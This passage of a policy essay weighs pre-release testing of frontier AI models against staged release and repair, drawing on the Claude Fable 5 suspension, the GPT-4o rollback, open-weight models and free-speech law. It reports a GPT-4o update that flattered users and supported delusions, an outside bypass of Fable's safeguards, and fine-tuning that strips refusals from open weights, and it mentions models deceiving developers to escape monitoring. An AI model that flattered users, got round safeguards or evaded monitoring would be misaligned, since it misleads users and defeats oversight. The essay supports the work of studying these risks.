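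Some developers now support earlier checks, at least in principle. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September. The accord is voluntary, so it does not close the gaps in the laws.

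Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes that federal law require a risk assessment each time a company starts to train or internally deploy a new frontier model. He also wants the government to be able to block internal deployments and commercial releases if the risk to the public is unacceptable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland supports that power but thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is still weak.

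Earlier testing also has drawbacks. The model is unfinished, so some results will soon be out of date, and the testers need access to a company's most sensitive systems. A compulsory review before staff can use a model would also delay the internal work that often reveals the model's faults. Requiring approval at this stage would therefore need a stronger justification than requiring companies to assess and report the risks.

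### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A staged release could reconcile some of these demands. Governments can test the model while a limited group uses it, and the people who most need it don't have to wait for the public launch.

The best-known case, which Lyons cites against a government mandate, is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave a small coalition access through Project Glasswing. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the first partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

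Partners could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, then repair them before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic had already found thousands of serious flaws with it, and most were still unrepaired when the programme started. The preview gave defenders a head start, but a short preview has limits because a model can find a flaw in hours, while maintainers need longer to check the report, write a repair and get users to install it.

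The preview did not lead to a public release of the same product. By June Anthropic had moved on to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it withdrew after the Commerce Department's directive. After two months with trusted partners, it was evidently still unclear what the government would accept, and there was no agreed standard for moving from one stage to the next.

Partners in a preview also learn different things than testers do. They find out whether the model works on real code and where it makes mistakes. The developer can learn what legitimate security work looks like, which should help it write filters that don't block defenders. But a company repairing its own software has little reason to try to break the model's safeguards, so a preview alone can't show that public access would be safe. The developer also needs testers to attack the model deliberately.

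### Stages inside the companies

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from staff use to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or decide against a release.

OpenAI's main protection changes from stage to stage. During research, it relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. Staff use is much riskier, since the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the new model behaves. It also installs the same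 filters against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public, and monitors everything the model does.

Public release brings far more users, some of them hostile. OpenAI runs more evaluations and attacks its own safeguards, as it did with Astra. It also rechecks the warnings from its monitors during staff use, so each stage produces evidence for the next. After release, vetted biologists and security professionals can get access to extra capabilities.

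These rules partly address Kwon and Casper's worry that internal deployment may have no identifiable beginning. At OpenAI, a model's departure from the isolated research environment marks that beginning, and a law could require a risk assessment at that point. Staff could still give the model more permissions afterwards, so the assessment would have to either limit those permissions or be repeated. The bigger weakness is that OpenAI reviews itself. An internal advisory group can check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but neither is as independent as a public regulator would be.

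Anthropic has a rule for the second moment on the list, when a model starts to contribute to AI research. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Anthropic can still use the model for other work, such as safety research. Amodei announced the rule on 30 November as an experiment. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then do the same.

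The wait ends after 14 days, and the announced rule does not require the model to pass an evaluation first. Even SecureBio's 18-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra would not have fitted in that time. Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which would leave time for a full test and some repairs. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between the two periods to investor pressure and competition between AI companies. Competition would be less of an obstacle if the law imposed the longer wait on every developer.

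For public access, by contrast, Anthropic has made release depend on results. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, which has delayed some launches. This addresses the danger more directly, but outsiders can't tell how much improvement would be enough.

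Critics disagree about whether a 14-day wait achieves much. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it almost absurdly short because he thinks the race towards self-improving AI is so dangerous. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, is more positive. In his group's model, a 14-day wait used throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

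These are medians from wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait rests on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The figures also measure delay, not safety. Two weeks would be worth much more if someone used them to find a dangerous fault than if the model sat unused.

### Who becomes a trusted partner

Trusted partners are organisations that get a model before the public because the developer, the government or both have judged them suitable. Giving only these partners access creates new problems, even when it makes the model safer.

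The most obvious problem with a limited preview is that it gives partners a commercial advantage. A partner can repair its own products first, and if the preview allows other work, it can also develop new products while rivals wait. Partners are often already large companies, and there is a good reason to choose them, because repairing a widely used browser or cloud service protects everyone who depends on it. But that reason applies only to security work, not to general commercial use, so a developer could limit the preview to finding and fixing flaws. It could also include the volunteers who maintain small but important open-source projects. A fixed end date is useful because the partners' advantage grows with the length of the preview.

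Another difficulty is that, under Executive Order 14409, developers and officials choose the partners without public criteria. In June, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government, a company left off the list could not tell whether it had failed a security check, had never been considered or had fallen out of favour. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of partners might help attackers choose targets. The government could still publish the criteria, such as how many people rely on an organisation's software and whether it can protect the model from theft, and offer a way to appeal.

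Even a fair selection produces a group that is unlike the public. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer by accident once in every million conversations, and 50 partners have 100 conversations a day each for 40 days. That makes 200,000 conversations, and the chance that the fault appears at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>200,000</sup> ≈ 18%

If a fault occurs in one in a million conversations and the public has ten million conversations a day after release, the fault will appear about ten times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it during the preview, the partners would need about three million conversations, which would take 600 days at 5,000 conversations a day.

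The calculation overstates how many faults previews reveal because it assumes that partners use the model as the public does. Vetted security teams will rarely ask for relationship advice or for help making a pathogen, so some faults might never appear, however long the preview lasted. Adding more partners of the same kind would not help much. A developer would learn more from a second stage with a few thousand ordinary users and testers who imitate the rare malicious ones.

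## Whether release and repair can stand in for testing first

Limited previews miss many rare faults, so some will reach the public. The software argument's fourth premise is that developers can find and repair these faults quickly once many people use a model. AI companies often call this approach iterative deployment. They release in steps and use what they learn from each one to improve the next.

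Ordinary software teams have good reasons to release changes and repair them afterward. A team that sends a small change to perhaps 1% of users can compare their errors with everyone else's and roll the change back if something gets worse. It also knows where to look for the cause, because it changed only one thing.

Suppose an update makes an AI agent delete a customer's file by mistake in one of every 10,000 sessions, and customers run a million sessions a day. The developer needs ten complaints to notice the fault and one more day to withdraw the update. If everyone gets the update at once, 100 customers lose a file each day, so the developer notices within two and a half hours. Another 100 customers lose files before the developer withdraws the update, for a total of 110. If only 1% of customers get the update, the developer takes ten days to notice, but only 11 customers lose a file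 before the update is withdrawn.

Releasing software in stages reduces the damage done while a fault is being repaired, which is why CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its faulty update crashed computers in 2024. The first ten losses still happen, because the developer learns about the fault from them. Staging therefore helps only if those first losses are tolerable.

### What surveys of software teams found

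The best-known evidence for small, frequent releases comes from DORA, a research programme now owned by Google Cloud. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) sorted software teams into four groups using four measures: how often they released, how long a finished change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of their changes failed. The best group was both faster and more reliable than the worst. It released 208 times as often and recovered 2,604 times as fast, and its changes were a seventh as likely to fail.

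DORA also asked about formal approval, in which an outside board or a senior manager has to agree to significant changes. Respondents whose organisations had such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the worst group, and DORA found no evidence that these organisations had lower failure rates. Its data supported the idea that extra approvals lead teams to release larger batches less often, and that larger batches fail more. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best group.

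Forsgren, Humble and Kim reached a similar result in *Accelerate*, a 2018 book based on earlier rounds of the research. Outside approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery, but not with the failure rate. They called it "worse than having no change approval process at all". But requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance, according to *Management Practices for Software*, a set of reader's notes on the book. Governments that want to test a few very capable models are proposing something closer to this policy than to a board that must approve every change.

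DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 data. It recommends having colleagues review each other's changes and using automated tests to catch faults early. It also lists "treating all changes equally" as a common mistake and advises teams to identify high-risk changes early and give them extra scrutiny.

Later surveys complicate the claim that speed and reliability go together. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, found that teams using more AI delivered software faster but less reliably. DORA attributes this to teams adapting for speed before their testing and other systems have caught up. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report similarly says that organisations without strong reviews and clear workflows get more chaos when they adopt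 AI.

Spotify responded to this kind of pressure by strengthening its means of repair. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company changed its testing, rollback capacity and observability (the ability to tell what a system is doing from its data).

### What the surveys leave out

Almost 1,000 people answered the 2019 survey. DORA recruited them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably leans towards organisations that already favour these methods. They described their own teams at a single point in time. About 12% of them, roughly 120 people, were in the worst group.

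DORA counted slow release as poor performance, and outside approval takes time, so some of the association behind the figure of 2.6 was almost guaranteed. The failure rate is a better test, but cause and effect could run in either direction. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. If teams with more failures tend to be the ones adding approvals, a survey could show no benefit from approval even if approval prevents some failures.

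In *A review of Accelerate*, a practising software engineer considers the book's main recommendations mostly fine but doubts that its research scientifically validated them. The engineer also complains of sloppy statistical language. The 2019 report has an example, a sentence stating that earlier research found heavy approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Read literally, this means that heavy approval went with fewer failures, which contradicts the surrounding argument.

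The surveys are weakest at measuring rare, severe harm. They count a change that slows a website for ten minutes and one that wipes a hospital's records as one failure each. Suppose outside approval halves the chance of a disastrous change, from one in 100,000 to one in 200,000. If 1,000 teams make 100 changes each, they would cause an average of one disaster without approval and 0.5 with it. No survey of that size could detect the difference, and DORA's respondents reported their failure rates only in broad bands, the lowest of which was 0 to 15%.

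A change board also typically judges a change without running the software, while AI testers such as CAISI and SecureBio run the model and record what it does. DORA's findings are a reasonable argument against making a government board approve every update to a model, but not against testing, which DORA wants more of.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 is a good example of quick repair. The company released the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April, and the model became sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. It praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at the time at about 500 million.

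OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated test results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt "slightly off". OpenAI chose the positive results over their impressions and launched the update.

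The A/B test was the kind of small first release that the engineering case supports. It failed because the results OpenAI looked at included thumbs-up ratings, and the model had been trained partly to win approval, so the tendency that made it faulty also helped it do well. A staged release can stop a fault only if someone measures something that reveals it.

After launch, users and outside AI experts complained publicly. OpenAI watched the early signs for two days and by Sunday 27 April could see that something was wrong. Late that night, three days after the rollout began, it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours and finished about five days after the rollout began.

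The rollback was fast, and critics of testing first can fairly point out that the public exposed a fault OpenAI's formal tests had missed. But expert testers had partly noticed it before launch, so the decision to release the model was as much at fault as the tests. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could encourage anger or impulsive actions, and rolling it back doesn't undo what someone did on its advice that weekend.

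OpenAI responded largely by strengthening its checks before release. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It expected real-world use to help it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone. But even after this quick repair, it planned to test for known severe risks, such as help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons, before launch rather than rely on fixing them afterward.

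### The suspension of Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is a harder case, because governments helped test it before release and one of them forced it offline days later. Anthropic released Fable, the public version of Mythos 5 with much stronger safeguards, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private firms and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior.

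Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around the safeguards. This method had led Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a company source, that the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

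The order used export controls. By several accounts, it was the first such measure aimed at specific AI models rather than chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). It barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

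Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair, a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more of legitimate users' harmless requests during routine coding.

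The two sides still disagree about how serious the finding was. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. But Digital Today, a South Korean news outlet, reports that before acting, the administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient.

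Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites David Sacks, who wrote that the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said it had never refused to fix anything and had received no details. Another motive may have been concern that China could copy the model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers, as Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports.

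Opponents of testing first can argue that thousands of hours of testing, with two governments involved, missed a weakness that outsiders reported within days. The developer then switched the model off in an evening and repaired it in under three weeks. Opponents can add that the government's reaction did more damage than the weakness, because it took the model away from customers around the world, including people who use it to defend computers.

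Supporters of testing before release can say that the tests got the important question right, which was whether Fable had a universal jailbreak. Testers had looked hardest for one, and nobody had found one by the time Fable returned. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely. And if the government was right about the danger, attackers had already had three days to use the model.

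The supporters' first point seems the stronger one, because a test that finds no broad failure doesn't rule out a narrow one. The case provides little evidence about severe harm, though, since neither side has pointed to an attack that used the weakness. It is better evidence that an agreement was missing before launch on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Without one, officials and the company had to argue about it on a Friday afternoon.

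### When repair is enough

Repair can replace testing first when four conditions hold:

- Somebody notices the harm.
- They notice it soon.
- The damage done before the repair is limited.
- The developer can withdraw the product, and withdrawing it stops the harm.

GPT-4o met them reasonably well, and three imaginary faults in hosted models show how quickly they can fail:

| Condition | Rude chatbot | Faulty coding agent | Help with a biological weapon |
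|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | Yes, users complain | Crashes, yes; hidden security flaws, often not | Unlikely, since the user hides it |
| Soon | Within days | Anywhere from minutes to years | Perhaps only after an attack |
| Limited damage | Yes, mostly | Depends on what the agent can reach | No |
| Withdrawal stops the harm | Yes | Partly, because the faulty code remains | No, because the user keeps the knowledge |

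A compulsory government test for the rude chatbot would waste everyone's time. The public is much better than a laboratory at discovering what annoys people, and the developer loses customers if it does nothing about it.

The coding agent falls in between, and how easily its faults can be repaired depends largely on its customers. A business that tests the agent's code and can restore its files may lose only an afternoon to a fault. If the agent can change a live payment system with nobody checking, the damage may be done before anyone complains. A subtle security flaw is worse still, since thousands of businesses may have built it into their products before anyone finds it. Withdrawing the agent prevents new flaws but doesn't remove existing ones. Developers can make repair easier by limiting the agent's permissions at first and recording which code it wrote.

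A model helping someone build a biological weapon meets none of the four conditions. A user who gets this help has no reason to complain, and the first public sign might be an outbreak. Releasing the model in stages doesn't solve this, since a single case could be a catastrophe. Testing before release doesn't guarantee safety, but it is one of the few ways to learn about the danger before the harm occurs.

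The conditions are easier to meet if someone notices the weakness before anyone uses it to do harm, as appears to have happened with Fable, when researchers found a bypass and reported it. A developer can make this more likely by paying outsiders to attack its models and by watching for suspicious requests. Much then depends on whether the people who report weaknesses find them before the people who exploit them. Testing before release gives those who report them a head start, which they don't have if both groups start looking at launch. Once an open-weight model is released, even finding a weakness first may not help, because the developer cannot withdraw the model.

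A model may also belong in more than one column of the table, since the same release can be rude, write bad code and contain detailed knowledge of virology. A government could therefore leave most faults to be repaired after release and still require tests for a few severe ones. This weakens the fourth premise as an argument against all testing, but it doesn't justify testing for every fault.

### Monitoring after release

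Repair needs monitoring, and for severe misuse that means keeping records of what people ask. Anthropic required customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks and shut them down, though it admitted that this had real drawbacks with customers. A government could require developers to keep such records and let auditors check that the monitoring works, which would be much less intrusive than having officials read the conversations.

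Monitoring also has limits that no record-keeping can remove. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous conversations, the developer bans a user the first time it catches one, and banned users cannot return. A persistent user completes an average of (1 − p)/p dangerous conversations before the ban, where p is the share the monitor catches. Here that average is about 0.11, so 100 such users would complete about 11 dangerous conversations between them. The developer could accept that if the conversations were about shoplifting, but not if they were about making a pathogen. For those, it would need safeguards that block the answer rather than report it later.

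Government agencies need enough staff to act on what developers find. Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse in which developers and operators of critical infrastructure share and repair software vulnerabilities. But the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies responsible for the order's classified tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The White House has proposed cutting the agency's budget by a further $700 million. An administration that prefers repair to testing arguably needs to strengthen this agency, because repair leaves more of the work until after release.

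### Reporting incidents and near misses

A government also needs to hear about incidents before they spread. Under California's SB 53, developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit is 72 hours. The difference matters when developers rely on repair after release. OpenAI found and reversed its GPT-4o fault in about five days, which is longer than New York's limit but shorter than California's general one.

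The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Under California's law, stolen weights or a loss of control count as incidents only if they lead to death or injury. The law does cover one kind of warning sign, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A newly found jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm would probably not count. But repair works best before a flaw has caused harm, so a law built around repair would also require reports of serious near misses.

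Developers would then need to know which near misses are serious, or they would report too many trivial ones to the state. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that would score a jailbreak on four questions: how much it adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same work. Officials might well have scored it differently, but they and the company would have been using the same criteria.

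Anthropic has also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. The promise is voluntary and covers only one company. In June, the warning about Fable reached officials through private contacts with Amazon and other firms. Such contacts are a poor substitute for a reporting system, because a small research group that found a worse flaw might not know whom to contact.

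### A lawful power to halt a model

A developer may disagree that its model is dangerous, or may put off an expensive withdrawal, so relying on repair after release requires someone who can overrule the developer. In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but argued that the order of 12 June met none of these standards.

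Some of the government's harshest critics agree that the White House must be able to demand the withdrawal of such a model. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that there was no real jailbreak, but it still argues for this power and for some deference to the White House in an emergency. An earlier post in the series, *The Once and Future Fable 2*, warns that the company may be the one in the wrong next time.

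Export controls are a poor tool for dealing with jailbreaks because they restrict people by nationality, and a jailbreak is just as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal. Because of that mismatch, an order about foreigners cut off everyone. The Brennan Center points out that this order also came before the government could have set up the voluntary testing process in its own executive order. Even so, officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order.

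Keeping its reasons secret also exposes the government to suspicion about its motives. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration deny that the feud influenced the June order, but the government has published neither a standard nor its evidence, so it has little to show people who doubt them.

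The European Commission's existing powers over models already on the market offer a clearer route. In the United States, the closest attempts in 2026 are the stalled bill from Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar and Adam Conner's proposal for a temporary power to stop a model. Both would let developers go to court. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would help less, because its penalties apply to developers that don't cooperate with testing, not to models that turn out to be dangerous.

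If a law relied on repair after release, officials would need the power to halt a model already on sale, and to do so within hours. Court review usually takes far longer, so a sensible law would let the order take effect at once and expire after a week or two unless the government proved its case. Officials would give the developer written reasons and the evidence, the latter in a secure setting if necessary.

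The law should also offer milder steps than a full shutdown. When Fable's repaired classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. An order could have required Anthropic to send a much wider range of cybersecurity requests to the older model until a repair was ready. Security professionals would have lost some capability for a couple of weeks, but hundreds of millions of other users could have kept using Fable and would have noticed little change.

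Someone independent also has to decide when a repaired model is fit to return. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". A government that relied entirely on repair would still need testers with similar access and skill, often at a few hours' notice. Testers who had examined the model before release could start much faster.

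## Models whose weights anyone can download

Officials can halt a model only while somebody controls the running copies. Anthropic could take Fable offline in one evening because it was a hosted model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take that model offline. The fifth premise of the software argument, that regulators cannot control the release of an open model, is based on this.

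### What changes when the weights are public

A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten a filter after someone gets past it, and withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists these options and notes that a developer permanently loses them once it publishes the weights. Copies may run on private servers that nobody can monitor. The developer can publish a safer version later, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

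Refusal training remains in a model's weights when they are published, but anyone who has the weights can train them further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI researchers rewarded gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while it kept its general abilities. The published version's refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with the model.

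Other people also publish altered copies. Many are useful, such as versions adapted to a particular language or profession, but some are labeled "uncensored". Others merge the weights of several models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study of merging by Hammoud and colleagues, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". Someone who merges models may not have tested any of them for safety.

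Publishing a model's weights helps testers in one respect, because a downloaded file does not change. The premise that models change constantly therefore hardly applies to the original weights, though it applies fully to versions that other people have altered.

### Who would submit the model

An approval regime needs an applicant, which for a hosted model is obviously the company running it. But the publisher of an open model might be a university, a volunteer group, a foreign company or someone who has modified another developer's work.

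A training threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would exempt most universities and volunteers, since few could afford a run that large. A volunteer group that crossed the threshold with donated computing might have no legal entity that could apply for approval or pay a fine. In that rare case, the law could make the main supplier of computing responsible.

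People who modify models are a bigger problem. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it, far below the one-third at which the European Commission treats a modifier as a new provider. A threshold low enough to cover that work would also cover thousands of hobbyists. It would be more sensible to hold the original developer responsible for changes it could foresee, especially the removal of refusals, and to hold modifiers responsible for dangerous abilities they add. Even then, a regulator could enforce the modifiers' duty only against people it could identify.

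Foreign companies matter most because the strongest open models in mid-2026 were Chinese. An American law could stop American firms from hosting an unapproved Chinese model, but it could not make the developer apply for approval before publishing it. A voluntary scheme has even less influence over foreign developers. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that the White House framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two of the leading Chinese models.

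The case for testing before release is strongest for open models, because relying on repairs after release requires, among other things, being able to withdraw the model, which is never possible once people can download the weights. But a national approval regime is also hardest to enforce for these models. Blocking a release keeps new abilities from attackers if the regulated developer's model is far more capable than any open rival, but if an equally capable foreign model is already public, the delay does almost nothing for safety and the regulated developer loses users.

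### The case for publishing

Supporters of open models see publishing a model's weights as a benefit in itself. Anyone with enough computing power can examine a published model without asking its developer, whereas many providers of hosted models have terms that could restrict such research. UK AISI's own Model Transparency team does safety research that needs access to weights. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and rely on a version that no supplier will change or retire.

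Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far. Low prices help both attackers and defenders, but defenders sometimes have no alternative to open models. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

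The industry's main argument against restrictions is competition. In an open letter, large American technology companies warned that restrictions could drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it sells the chips people use to run them. But successive administrations have also supported open publication. In 2024, President Biden's Commerce Department saw no need yet for restrictions (Fortune, 2024). The law firm Paul Hastings notes that the Trump administration, in its 2025 AI Action Plan, called open models vital for innovation and academic research.

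Small developers also complain that a large company can keep lawyers and testers on staff, while a laboratory with twenty people has to take researchers away from their work to do those jobs. Secret rules add to this disadvantage. Critics warn that, while the American framework stays private, Washington may be deciding who gets a head start (Nolan, 2026).

These are good reasons to avoid long delays and to exempt weak models. They are less persuasive against a short test of a very capable model, since a model found to be safe could still be released to everyone afterwards. The argument from outside scrutiny is also weaker for models than for ordinary open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the maintainers fix it and users have good reason to install the fix, but a person who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install a safer version.

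### The free-speech objection

In the United States, open-source developers can also argue that the Constitution protects publication. The argument has four steps:

1. Publishing weights is speech, which the First Amendment protects.
2. A rule that forbids publication until an official agrees is a prior restraint, which means that it stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.
3. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional and allow them only in narrow circumstances.
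4. The danger from a particular model is too speculative to qualify.

Mark and Scher (2025) review the case law in *Governing AI R&D*. They favour restricting dangerous models, but they take the objection seriously and advise lawmakers to assume that AI models will get a high level of protection.

The main precedent for the first step is a case from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government restricted how he could publish it by requiring a licence to export such software. A federal district court agreed that his source code was speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the ruling protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers read and discuss, but probably not the weights. People don't use these billions of numbers to communicate ideas, and the weights instruct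 a machine rather than a person.

Defenders of open publication can reasonably reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so separating what it does from what it expresses is harder than with most software. Researchers also study weights to learn how models work, so publishing them communicates something to other people. And the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or a model's output is speech.

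A classic prior restraint is an order that forbids publication. When the US government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it had to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", and it failed. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject. A government that tried to suppress weights already circulating abroad would face much the same difficulty.

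Courts are more tolerant of administrative restraints, such as licensing schemes. According to Mark and Scher, a licensing scheme needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. These requirements would rule out a compulsory version of the current American arrangement, because its criteria are secret, and would make a queue of several months legally risky. If a court found that the rule had nothing to do with the content of speech, even these safeguards might be unnecessary.

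At the fourth step, a court might decide that the rule restricts speech because of its content, since testers often judge a model by the text it writes, such as an answer about a pathogen. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Critics can add that training a model to pass safety tests may change its answers on unrelated subjects, including politics.

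Mark and Scher reply that the Supreme Court accepted a security interest of this kind in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect a court to find the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons more convincing than the risk that humans lose control of AI. Courts have also upheld limits on software based on what it does, including export controls on a program that simulates nuclear reactions.

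The objection is therefore strong against a ban or an open-ended veto, and weaker against a licence with published standards, a deadline and a right of appeal. It is weaker still against a duty to hand over the weights for testing that leaves the developer free to publish them whatever the result. In any case, a president cannot impose compulsory licensing by order alone. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that such licensing would need a plausible basis in statute, which the June order doesn't invoke.

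### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the best-documented example of testing an open model before publication. Before releasing two gpt-oss models in August 2025, the company's researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch.

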